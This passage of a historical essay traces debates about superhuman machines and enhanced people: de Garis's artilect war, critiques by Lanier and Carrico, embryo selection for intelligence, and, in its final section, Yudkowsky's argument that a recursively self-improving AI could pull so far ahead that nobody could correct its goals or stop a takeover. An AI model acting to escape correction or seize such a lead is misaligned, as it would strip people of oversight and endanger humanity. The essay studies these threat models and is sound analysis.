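The Australian computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who designed artificial brains in Japan, the United States and China, shared Moravec's admiration for the machines but not his calm. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) predicted that whether to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects, would become the main political issue of the 21st century. His 2005 book *The Artilect War* divides humanity into three camps. Cosmists want to build godlike machines, Terrans want to stop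 them, and Cyborgs (or Cyborgists) want to become such machines by adding components to their brains.

In a conference paper that shares the title of his book *The Artilect War*, de Garis put the artilects' mental capacity at trillions of trillions of times the human level. The figure comes from physics. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he asked his interviewer to imagine a grain of sand in which every atom stores one bit and switches a trillion times a second. A grain has roughly 10¹⁹ atoms, so it would switch 10³¹ times a second, a hundred trillion times Bostrom's higher estimate for the brain and far more than the factor of "a billion or something" that de Garis mentioned. A few tonnes of such matter would reach trillions of trillions. With ordinary logic the grain would also give off at least 30 gigawatts of heat, so the design would need a kind of computing that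 wastes almost no energy. Even then, de Garis had calculated only how fast such matter could switch, not whether anyone could make it think.

De Garis argued that the Terrans and Cosmists would go to war. Terrans would reason that artilects might one day regard humans as pests and could easily exterminate us, so they would be willing to kill the Cosmists to save the species. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* de Garis noted that about 200 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century. He expected late twenty-first-century weapons to cause billions of deaths, or "gigadeath". Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) compared the book to the premise of a summer blockbuster but warned readers that he was serious.

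De Garis did not see cyborgs as a compromise. If parents added that grain of sand to a newborn's brain, he said, the baby would be an artilect and no longer human. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, he expected the Terrans to fight Cyborgists as well as Cosmists, because an advanced cyborg could exterminate humanity just as a machine could. Few writers of the period put altered people and machines so clearly in the same category.

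Moravec had imagined a more peaceful separation than de Garis. Finney (1997) compared the two in a mailing list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, and noted that both imagined the machines or their builders leaving the Earth. Moravec thought this would bring stability for a while because the machines in space would leave the planet alone. De Garis's Terrans would never allow the departure, since anything that left could come back.

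The Terrans' reasoning leads to the first strike that Annas feared, but earlier, because ordinary people attack the builders before anything superhuman exists. This is a plausible motive for violence but a weaker reason to expect a world war, since a Terran majority could pass laws and send the police to the laboratories. War would follow only if Cosmists controlled a government or an army. De Garis extrapolated the figure of billions of deaths from improvements in weapons, and he placed the war in the second half of the century, so his prediction can't be checked yet. He considered himself a Cosmist, though a worried one, and continued to build artificial brains.

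### What Bostrom's definition asks of our successors

Bostrom's definition of existential risk is not limited to *Homo sapiens*, so it allows for the peaceful succession that Moravec imagined, but it has odd consequences for de Garis's war. A war that killed billions would not be existential if the survivors recovered and eventually became posthuman, while a complete Terran victory might be, because Bostrom counted a permanent failure to become posthuman as a crunch. A Terran could fairly complain that the definition favours the other side from the start.

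It favours successors only if they also realise a good part of what intelligent life could become. This rules out the outcomes Bostrom called shrieks and whimpers, however impressive the machines in them. He later imagined, in *Superintelligence* (2014), a technically brilliant civilisation in which nobody is conscious, and called it a Disneyland without children. So the successors would need to be conscious and have lives worth living.

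The Cosmists' argument from sheer mental capacity does not meet this requirement. Moravec's argument might, since he thought robots would have inner lives, but nobody knew how to test for them. Even splendid successors would not excuse killing the people in the way. Bostrom classified outcomes for intelligent life as a whole, which leaves open what we owe to people already alive.

### Lanier on software

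De Garis reasoned from the number of atoms, and Moravec based his dates on the falling price of computing. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thought that such forecasters went wrong by reasoning from hardware in this way. He attacked six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism", the last being that computers would become the masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Some of his objections were philosophical, but he asked readers to judge his case against this last belief separately, and that case was mostly about software.

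He accepted that hardware doubled in speed about every year and a half, which makes a computer a million times faster in 30 years. But software did not keep up. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new one was far faster in every way, yet it had to run overnight to do the same job.

Lanier gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the time needed to solve it. Different parts of a machine improve at different rates, so the slowest holds back the rest, as when disks grew faster than the connections to them. Programmers have to build on old code that nobody dares to replace, and they are always in a hurry. Above all, software is brittle, meaning it "breaks before it bends". He repeated this complaint more than five years later in *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006).

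Somebody has to write the program that starts computers designing their own successors, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. He thought believers had quietly given up on writing it and hoped it would evolve instead. Over a decade of work on evolving software had produced some impressive isolated results but no general improvement. He also suspected a trade-off between how fast something can change and how much. Germs, for example, quickly become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to turn into owls.

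The laptop comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new laptop had far more files to index. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", meaning that he was too close to current difficulties to see where the trend leads. Kurzweil gave the example of biochemists in 1985, who had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and thought a plan to finish in 15 years was absurd. But if output doubles every year, the whole job takes about 14 years.

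The genome example is a good rebuttal to people who assume progress will continue at today's pace. It supports Kurzweil's own forecast less well, because geneticists in 1985 knew what a finished sequence would be and could measure how much they had done, while nobody could say what fraction of a mind programmers had written. Lanier was right that faster hardware wouldn't provide the missing ideas, but he mistakenly judged what was possible from programs that people wrote by hand. Software that learns from data has since gone well beyond what he expected.

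Lanier himself feared that the very rich would use biotechnology to become a different species by the middle of the century, with cleverer and happier children, and perhaps a gift for empathy that extended only to their own kind. If bad software kept biological changes very hard to design and check, near-immortality would be expensive and only the rich would have it. Yet he also called bad software our species' "best insurance", because cheap and reliable control of biology would give anyone access to terrible weapons.

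A respected computer scientist thought superhuman robots were absurd but considered a genetically enhanced upper class almost too obvious to mention. These views don't fit together perfectly, because technology too unreliable to produce a superhuman machine may also be too unreliable to produce a superhuman child, however much the family can pay.

### Carrico and his commenters

In the autumn of 2007 Dale Carrico argued on his blog that "superlative" talk about technology was a kind of displaced religion. Carrico taught rhetoric at Berkeley and knew the transhumanists well, as he was a fellow of Hughes's Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He went further than Robin Hanson, who doubted that one machine would suddenly pull ahead but took the machines themselves seriously.

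In *Still More on Superlativity*, Carrico (2007) used "superlative" to mean treating technology as though it developed by itself and had a sublime significance. He did not mean large changes, which he also expected. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched three transhumanist hopes with attributes of God. He paired superintelligence with omniscience, very long life with omnipotence, and material abundance with perfect benevolence. Theologians had never reconciled these attributes, since a being that can do anything seems unable to know everything in advance. Carrico thought the transhumanist hopes took their emotional force from the divine attributes and their meaning from ordinary things like knowledge, health care and shared wealth.

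Carrico cared most about the present. *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007) explains why he paid attention to so small a group: its members preferred experts to democratic debate, and people in power could easily borrow their ideas. When Anissimov, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, told him that we have a duty to make sure any superintelligence cares about humanity as a whole, Carrico counted the conditions the claim depended on. He wrote that such talk could divert funding from more urgent needs, and that anyone worried about dangerous software should work on malware, automated weapons and secret military budgets. He also predicted that only companies and the military would have the resources to build a superintelligence, which was a better guess than many in the movement made.

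The replies on Carrico's blog were often more careful than the posts. Nick Tarleton agreed that it is usually sensible to distrust anything that sounds religious, but said that "reality is under no obligation" to follow that rule. He argued that whether a small group could build a powerful AI, and how soon, were largely technical questions, and that Carrico was in effect answering "not very urgent" without having considered them.

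An anonymous commenter asked Carrico and his allies when people should have begun to discuss nuclear weapons, and which achievements in AI would justify serious work on safety. The commenter suggested several, including software that translated better than 90% of human translators, vision that beat people at recognising objects, and proofs of major open problems in mathematics. A reader on Carrico's side answered that the discussion of nuclear weapons should have begun in 1939, when physicists already knew that fission worked. He agreed that most of the AI achievements would be "pretty interesting", but said no more about them. The question was a good one, because a sceptic who names no warning signs in advance is likely to miss them. Software has since beaten people at recognising objects on standard tests.

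A commenter on *The Superlative Summary* (2007), signing himself "Utilitarian", summarised Carrico's view in ten points and accepted several of them, including that literal immortality was impossible, that enthusiasts neglected politics, and that some AI entrepreneurs had been making wild claims for years. But he thought people take antibiotics and homeopathic remedies for similar reasons, so the motive behind a belief is little evidence of whether it is true. He wanted a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, like those that came later, and offered to help pay for one.

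Carrico replied that he wouldn't discuss feasibility until the believers could say what they meant by "intelligent", yet in the same reply he put the chance of two routes to advanced AI close to zero. These positions are inconsistent, because a concept too vague to discuss is also too vague for a probability. If he did have a probability, Tarleton was entitled to ask where it came from.

His ally in the thread quoted Bertrand Russell's advice to act only on what is probably true where a mistake would be disastrous. "Utilitarian" answered that this rule would almost never let him give money to a political campaign or to cancer research, since the chance that his contribution would change the outcome was closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. This misses part of Russell's point, which was about actions that do great harm if the belief behind them is false, such as burning heretics or what de Garis's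 Terrans would do. Paying a few people to think about AI safety is not an action of that kind.

The argument went on for years. Cannon (2009) accepted the case against superlatives in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* but denied that transhumanism needed them. Anissimov openly embraced all three superlatives as goals, and Carrico (2009) answered in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* that they weren't the kind of thing anyone could achieve.

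### The charges of distraction and eugenic ancestry

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known later version of Carrico's charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most of what people can. They say that companies exploit workers, sell biased systems and gather power while claiming to be saving humanity, and that this claim helps them avoid accountability. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a system for safety when nobody has specified what it is for.

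Gebru and Torres trace the whole "TESCREAL" bundle of ideologies, which includes transhumanism, to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres see the eugenicists' ranking of human beings by intelligence in recent writing too, including a 2002 passage by Bostrom on "dysgenic" pressures.

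O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, makes the related charge that today's technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Such self-interest is a good reason to want evidence from somebody else. But the charge applies much better to the head of an AI company than to people writing in 2005, who had no product to sell and mostly published on their own websites. It is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt, which would ruin the companies.

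In experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract from immediate harms. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and immediate harms remained their greater concern throughout. The experiments measured what ordinary readers worry about after a few headlines, not how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their money. Carrico expected the damage to occur in those legislatures and foundations, though in 2007 there was very little money to divert.

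The Transhumanist FAQ had responded to the charge of eugenics long before, condemning the coercive programmes of the twentieth century and favouring leaving decisions about reproduction to parents. That is a large difference, since compulsion did most of the harm. But leaving the choice to parents does not fully answer the complaint about ranking people, because parents who all choose by the same measure can rank people effectively without a government.

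The historical links between these ideas and eugenics do not settle whether a machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation and regression, yet people do not reject medical trials for using these methods. The argument about goals does not rely on any claim about human heredity. Refuting it requires showing that such machines are impossible, weak, or easy to correct.

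The early writers' intellectual background may explain what they overlooked. Bostrom's list of disasters, for example, omits rule by an enhanced minority. A simpler explanation is that he considered only harms that would ruin the whole future, and such oppression might not last. But an author who hopes that we will all be enhanced is unlikely to look for danger in enhanced people. Lanier, who didn't share that hope, put them at the top of his own list.

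## Would superhuman machines or superhuman people come first?

Unlike Lanier, most transhumanists expected superhuman machines to come before superhuman people. In the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that germline enhancement was unlikely ever to have a large impact because it would be too slow. Scientists would have to develop and test the methods, clinics would have to offer them widely, and a significant number of enhanced children would have to be born and grow up. He estimated that this would take "a minimum of forty or fifty years", which from 2003 means 2043 to 2053 at the earliest. He thought adults would probably have more powerful and direct ways to enhance themselves before then, such as nanomedicine, artificial intelligence, uploading or gene therapy.

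A year earlier he had written that parents would soon be able to give their children genes that correlate with intellectual capacity. The two statements are compatible because clinics can sell this service decades before the resulting children make any difference to the world, which is roughly what has happened.

### The dates for machines

Bostrom gave no date of his own for superintelligence in the FAQ, but he reported that many transhumanists, though not all, expected it in the first half of the century. *What is Transhumanism?* said that the vast majority expected both superintelligence and nanotechnology within a hundred years, and that many expected them well within the first third of the century. It admitted that such forecasts are difficult, since the moon landing came sooner than most people had expected and fusion power had still not arrived after half a century. In its view, there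 was more disagreement about superintelligence than about nanotechnology.

Forecasts for nanotechnology turned out to be worse. Well-informed people had expected the first working device around 2018, but nobody has built one. Bostrom expected four methods to overtake genetic enhancement, and two of them, nanomedicine and uploading, relied wholly or partly on nanotechnology.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to match the brain, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. He thought a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, which meant that judges conversing with it in writing would be unable to tell it from a person. He had bet on that date in 2002 against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

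In 2020, $1,000 bought a few hundred times less computing power than Kurzweil had forecast. A graphics card that sold for about $700 that year did about 3 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations a second. It was faster at the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, but still well short of 10¹⁶ operations a second.

### Computers that double while a child grows up

Bostrom multiplied four rough numbers to get his upper estimate of the brain's processing power, 10¹⁷ instructions a second, and noted that the total would be even higher if the branches of each neuron do much computing of their own. Moravec's figure was a thousand times lower. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so if computing power doubles every 18 months, computers would reach Bostrom's figure only 15 years after Moravec's.

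Forecasts for the largest computers were much more accurate than Kurzweil's forecast about price. Blue Gene/L was expected to reach 2 × 10¹⁴ instructions a second in 2005. Getting from there to 10¹⁷ required a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings, which at 18 months each would take until 2018 or 2019. In June 2018 Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran the standard benchmark at 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The match is partly luck, because benchmark operations aren't quite the same as the instructions in Bostrom's estimate, but it was still a good forecast of hardware. However, nobody had the software to give Summit a mind.

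Hawking's comparison between computers and modified children uses the same doubling. If computers double in performance every 18 months, they double 12 times in the 18 years a child takes to grow up, a factor of 4,096. Bostrom gave the recent doubling time as between 18 months and two years. At two years, computers would double nine times, a factor of 512, which is still far more than genetic changes might improve the child.

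The fastest computers beat even the higher figure. In the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, the leader in June 2001 did about 7 × 10¹² operations a second, and the leader in June 2019 did about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. The later machine was about 20,000 times as fast, partly because governments kept paying for larger machines.

A computer 4,096 times as fast would not be 4,096 times as intelligent. In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every line of play needs 35 times the work to look one move further and 1,225 times the work to look two moves further. With 4,096 times the speed, it could look ahead only one extra move by each side. Good chess programs do much better because they ignore most lines, but somebody had to work out which lines to ignore.

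Computer speed became more valuable once programs could learn. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable connections, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the network predicts its examples well. A faster computer can train a larger network on more examples, which often makes it more capable without a new idea from the programmers. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Doubling every 18 months gives only about 1.6-fold a year. Much of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Hawking was right that computers would improve much faster than children, but the trend he cited in speed and memory could not have produced that improvement alone.

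### Building an aeroplane or enlarging a bird

In the chapter he drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky argued that an artificial mind would probably come before a superhuman person. He considered a deliberately extreme case in which, before anyone builds an AI, somebody scans a human brain neuron by neuron, runs the copy on a computer and upgrades it until it is superintelligent.

A faithful copy of a human brain would have to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thought, so it would need far more computing power than the brain has. The scan would most probably require nanotechnology, which could probably also produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains together. For some years before the first upload, researchers would have had extremely detailed pictures of neural circuits at work, and presumably would have learned from them. Nobody could upgrade the copy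 without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. Yudkowsky concluded that people with this computing power and knowledge would already have what they needed to build an AI.

He compared building a superhuman machine to designing a Boeing 747 from scratch, and enhancing a person to enlarging a living bird to the same size and keeping it in the air. Designing the plane is hard, but it is easier than enlarging the bird.

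Vinge had argued in 1993 that amplifying humans should be easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in them. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that those solutions are hard to extend, because every part of the brain is adapted to work within narrow limits set by the other parts. Vinge's argument is stronger for small improvements, and Yudkowsky granted that taking an average person to an IQ of 140 is very different from taking a Nobel prizewinner beyond the human range. He cared only about the second, since anyone who wants a very clever person to work on a problem can look for one who already exists.

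Yudkowsky's practical reasons have held up well. He feared that regulators would not approve experiments on humans, and pointed out that even geniuses take years to learn their art. He did not claim much certainty, and wrote that he might change jobs if somebody found a way of augmenting people that was easier and safer than AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies his 2025 book with Soares, is blunter. It answers "No", and compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race against the Model T. The comparison illustrates the view but is not evidence for it, since everyone could already see a working car by 1908.

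Machines did pull ahead of enhanced people, but their builders did not first work out how intelligence works, although the comparison with aircraft design might suggest they would have to. Yudkowsky had allowed for this elsewhere in the chapter, warning that researchers might build a working AI without deeply understanding it. He also compared some early AI researchers to alchemists, because they believed that a layered neural network trained by backpropagation would be intelligent. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, so that a computer can adjust each one slightly to reduce the error. Today's leading AI models are very large layered neural networks trained this way, and their builders only partly understand how they reach their answers. The comparison was fair to the early researchers, who had no good grounds for their confidence, but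 the method later worked far better than the comparison suggests.

Uploading has progressed slowly. In 2024 an international team published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. By Bostrom's count, the human brain has some 700,000 times as many. The team used electron microscope images of very thin slices, one of the methods the FAQ had suggested, and did not need nanotechnology. A wiring diagram is still a long way from a running copy, which would also need a working model of each kind of neuron.

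### What choosing among embryos can do

Around 2005 nobody could usefully predict intelligence from DNA. Now companies can do it a little, using a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects from the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A clinic can then score each embryo from an IVF cycle, and the parents can implant the one with the highest score. Compared with choosing at random, they can expect a gain of about

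15 × √(R²/2) × E(n) IQ points

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of the variation in intelligence that the score predicts. It is divided by two because only about half of the relevant genetic variation occurs among embryos with the same parents. E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. With an R² of 0.10 and ten embryos, the gain is 15 × 0.224 × 1.54, or about 5 points.

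Extra embryos help less and less. With a hundred, E(n) is only 2.51, so ten times as many embryos bring about 60% more gain.

Ehud Karavani and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Cell* in 2019. They found that choosing among ten embryos would add about three IQ points and 2.9 centimetres of height, as Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports. Three points correspond to an R² of only about 0.03 in the formula. They also studied 28 large families with grown children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of them.

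Better scores have since raised the expected gain, but the R² that researchers report often overstates how useful a score is for choosing between embryos. A score can partly reflect differences between families other than the children's own genes. Children with certain variants may do well partly because their parents carry the same variants and create a different home, or because they belong to a better-off ethnic group. Siblings share much of this, so it does not help distinguish between embryos. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore have to test their scores on siblings, to see whether the one with the higher score does better.

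Polygenic scores can predict much less among siblings than among unrelated people. Emily Merchant, in an article from UC Davis, writes that the latest score for years of education accounts for about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) gives up to 11% for cognitive abilities among unrelated people. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) gives up to 18% for cognitive and educational outcomes, but warns that most studies compare people from different families.

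*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports the highest published within-family figure for intelligence. It tested a polygenic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Within families, a polygenic score one standard deviation higher went with a test result 0.355 standard deviations higher, which gives an R² of about 0.13 when squared. But the test had only 13 questions and took a few minutes, so chance affected the results a good deal. Correcting for this raised the 0.355 to 0.456 and the R² to about 0.21. The correction is reasonable in principle, because parents who select an embryo care about the child's ability, not the result of one noisy test.

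| Score used | R² | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As weak as the education score among siblings | 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| The worked example | 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Best sibling result, uncorrected | 0.13 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Best sibling result, corrected for the short test | 0.21 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| A perfect score for common variants | 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used the science of 2016 and 2017, puts the ceiling for selecting among ten embryos at nine points, close to the figure in the last row. That ceiling is based on an estimate that common variants explain about a third of the variance in current test scores. Better tests and rare variants could raise it somewhat.

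There are two reasons to treat the 7.4 as optimistic. The sibling study does not disclose the details of its score because a company uses it commercially. All three reviewers at first asked for those details, one recommended rejection without them, and the editor conceded that outsiders cannot verify how much variance the score predicts. The score also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people used to build it. In an American sample, its effect was about a third smaller in African Americans and about 40% smaller in East Asian Americans, though the second figure came from only 136 people.

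### The companies and their critics

Nucleus Genomics, a company in New York, sells this service but overstates its benefit. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), its founder announced in September 2026 that a new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The 14 points are the expected difference between the best and worst of ten embryos, but few parents would have picked the worst one without the service. According to the company's white paper, choosing the best embryo over an average one adds about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. Those figures match the formula if the company's score predicts 19% of the variance between siblings, as it claims.

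Many couples cannot choose among ten embryos. Exame reports that they often get only two or three viable ones from a cycle. Choosing among so few would gain about 3 or 4 points even with the best corrected score, and the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth.

A week before Nucleus's announcement, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. A simple calculation supports the watchdog's objection. If the score correlates at about 0.45 with intelligence among siblings, the top-scoring embryo of ten would be the smartest only a little more than one time in four, compared with one time in ten for a random choice. Selecting by score can therefore raise average intelligence while usually failing to find the smartest embryo, and customers could easily confuse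 these two results.

Most independent experts view polygenic embryo screening unfavourably, but they do not all object to the same thing. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that it is "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not use. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review of the research, reports similar warnings from other professional societies. Porneso (2026) observes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that the companies' promises have divided scientists.

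The geneticist Sasha Gusev is among the firmest critics of polygenic embryo selection. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he argues that it has limited use for traits like height and intelligence, where the gain depends on how much the trait varies within a family and how accurately the score predicts that variation. He sees a better case for selecting against disease, where choosing the embryo with the lowest risk might nearly halve the relative risk with some scores. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* reports that polygenic scores for 813 traits in the UK Biobank had an average accuracy of 1.6%, against 7.5% for a model with only age, sex and ancestry. This is a reason for caution about scores in general, though the best ones for intelligence are much more accurate than the average.

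Embryo-testing customers may not be seeking exceptional intelligence. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, one woman said she had paid about $10,000 mainly to have a healthy baby and found the other information interesting.

Embryo selection has so far had too little effect to create an existential threat or help avert one. IVF accounts for 2.8% of American births, so if every one of those families gained 7 IQ points, the average for all newborns would rise by about 0.2. The first children selected through Nucleus's embryo service, which began in 2025, will turn 18 from about 2044, just inside Bostrom's window for the earliest large effect. For there to be a "significant number" of such adults by then, many more parents would have to start selecting embryos soon.

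### Repeated selection and editing

A single choice among embryos cannot produce a superhuman. To gain 30 IQ points with the best corrected score, a couple would need about two billion embryos. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed more generously that a future score would capture all of the additive genetic variation, about half the total (an R² of 0.5). Choosing the best of ten embryos would then give 11.5 points, and the best of a hundred 18.8. They concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger ones possible over several generations.

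They also described a way to shorten those generations. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. *Iterated embryo selection* says that repeating the cycle could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations in much less time than a person takes to mature. At 7 points a round, five rounds would add at most 35 points, and probably fewer, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation. A score based on data from living people might also become unreliable for combinations of genes that no living person has.

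Producing eggs and sperm from human embryonic stem cells is the main obstacle. Scientists have bred mice from eggs they made in the laboratory, but clinics cannot do this for people. Even if they could, the last embryo would still have to grow up, so Hawking's full 18 years would follow the final round.

Editing is further behind than selection. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He targeted one gene and did not make the same change in all of the twins' cells. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a very small effect, so a useful enhancement would take many accurate edits in one embryo. Researchers would also have to know which variant in each region causes the effect, while the scores used in selection can rely on variants that tend to be inherited alongside the cause.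 Several American companies have begun work on editing embryos, mostly with the stated aim of preventing disease, but nobody is known to have produced a child with genes edited for intelligence.

Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait. Bostrom had listed gene therapy for adults among the methods likely to overtake germline enhancement, and he was right to expect progress in treating illness. In late 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved an edited-cell treatment for sickle cell anaemia, one of the disorders he had named as a likely early target. Doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them and put them back, which they can't do with a brain. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* says the main obstacles include the difficulty of delivering editing tools to brain cells and the damage the tools do to DNA.

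### How far the machines have come

While the first parents were choosing embryos for a few points of IQ, machines passed several tests that had seemed remote in 2005. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 answered about 77% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. People with doctorates whom the company had recruited scored about 70%. In July 2025 the official markers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, gave a Google DeepMind model 35 points out of 42, which was enough for a gold medal, though some of the teenagers scored higher.

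Passing Kurzweil's Turing test also looks much closer than it did when he made his bet. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who chatted in writing with both a person and GPT-4.5 for five minutes chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The researchers had told the model to play a particular character, and it did much worse without this instruction. The experiment does not settle the bet with Kapor, which requires hours of questioning by judges trying to identify the machine.

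Newer models are stronger than any of these, but a high exam score falls well short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers practically every field. Strictly speaking, neither superhuman machines nor superhuman people have arrived yet.

Machines are nevertheless far ahead. Embryo selection using the best current genetic scores might produce adults in the 2040s who are a few IQ points cleverer than they would otherwise have been, but still within the range of people already alive. Engineers can train a new AI model in months and run thousands of copies at once. Enhanced people could still come first if AI progress stopped for decades because the methods failed or governments halted the work, but technical failure now looks much less likely than Lanier thought.

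Kurzweil correctly expected machines to acquire general abilities in the 2020s. He thought researchers would develop the software largely by reverse-engineering the brain, but they did it mostly by training networks on enormous amounts of human writing. Bostrom was right that germline enhancement would be overtaken, but the nanomedicine and uploading that he expected to help overtake it have hardly progressed. His forecast of forty or fifty years has held up better than most, probably because so much of that time was needed for children to grow up.

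## Could one mind pull far ahead of all others?

Machines are well ahead of enhanced people, but that does not mean any single machine could rule. Bostrom's reassurances about laws and institutions apply to a mind somewhat ahead of others, but not to one so far ahead that it could take over the planet. If the lead stays small, the authorities have some chance of stopping a machine with bad goals, as they would a dangerous criminal. Once the lead is large enough, nobody can correct the machine's goals.

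In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky described a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence. His example was humans, who have all the technology even though chimpanzees are our close evolutionary relatives. He expected the first self-improving machine to gain a similar lead over everyone else, and much faster.

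### A loop that feeds itself

Humans improve themselves to a limited extent by learning and practising, and one discovery helps us make the next. But, as Yudkowsky observed, "we haven't rewritten the human brain", which makes those discoveries. An AI could rewrite its own code from scratch, including the code that does the rewriting. Writers now call this recursive self-improvement.

Such a machine might also seem to improve more suddenly than it really did. Yudkowsky (2006) thought that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between an amoeba and a human. A program that improved at a steady rate might therefore take years to reach the level of the village idiot and only weeks more to reach Einstein's.

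A simple series shows when the loop keeps going. Suppose a first improvement adds *a* points of ability, and each gain makes possible another gain *k* times as large. The total is

a + ak + ak² + ak³ + …

When *k* is below 1, the total gain approaches a/(1 − k). With *a* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they add up to 20. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

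| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 500 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 159 | about 11,600 | No limit |

A *k* of 1.1 has produced about two and a half times as much as a *k* of 0.9 after ten rounds, and more than a hundred times as much after fifty. Someone who saw only the early rounds could easily mistake one for the other. The points are on an imaginary scale, and a real *k* would change from round to round, probably falling as the easy improvements ran out.

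Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, compared the loop to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. The average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another is called *k*. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57.

On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 of the pile in place, Enrico Fermi's team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, because *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, was still below 1. Below 1, the radiation settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). After the team pulled the rod out another twelve inches, *k* reached 1.0006 and the radiation kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold.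 Yudkowsky's point was that a reactor behaves completely differently at 0.9994 and 1.0006, even though the two numbers are almost the same.

The reactor also shows that *k* alone does not determine speed. With *k* at 1.0006, the reaction took about 1,150 generations of neutrons to double. It doubled in two minutes because a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If a generation had lasted 20 years, doubling would have taken about 23,000 years.

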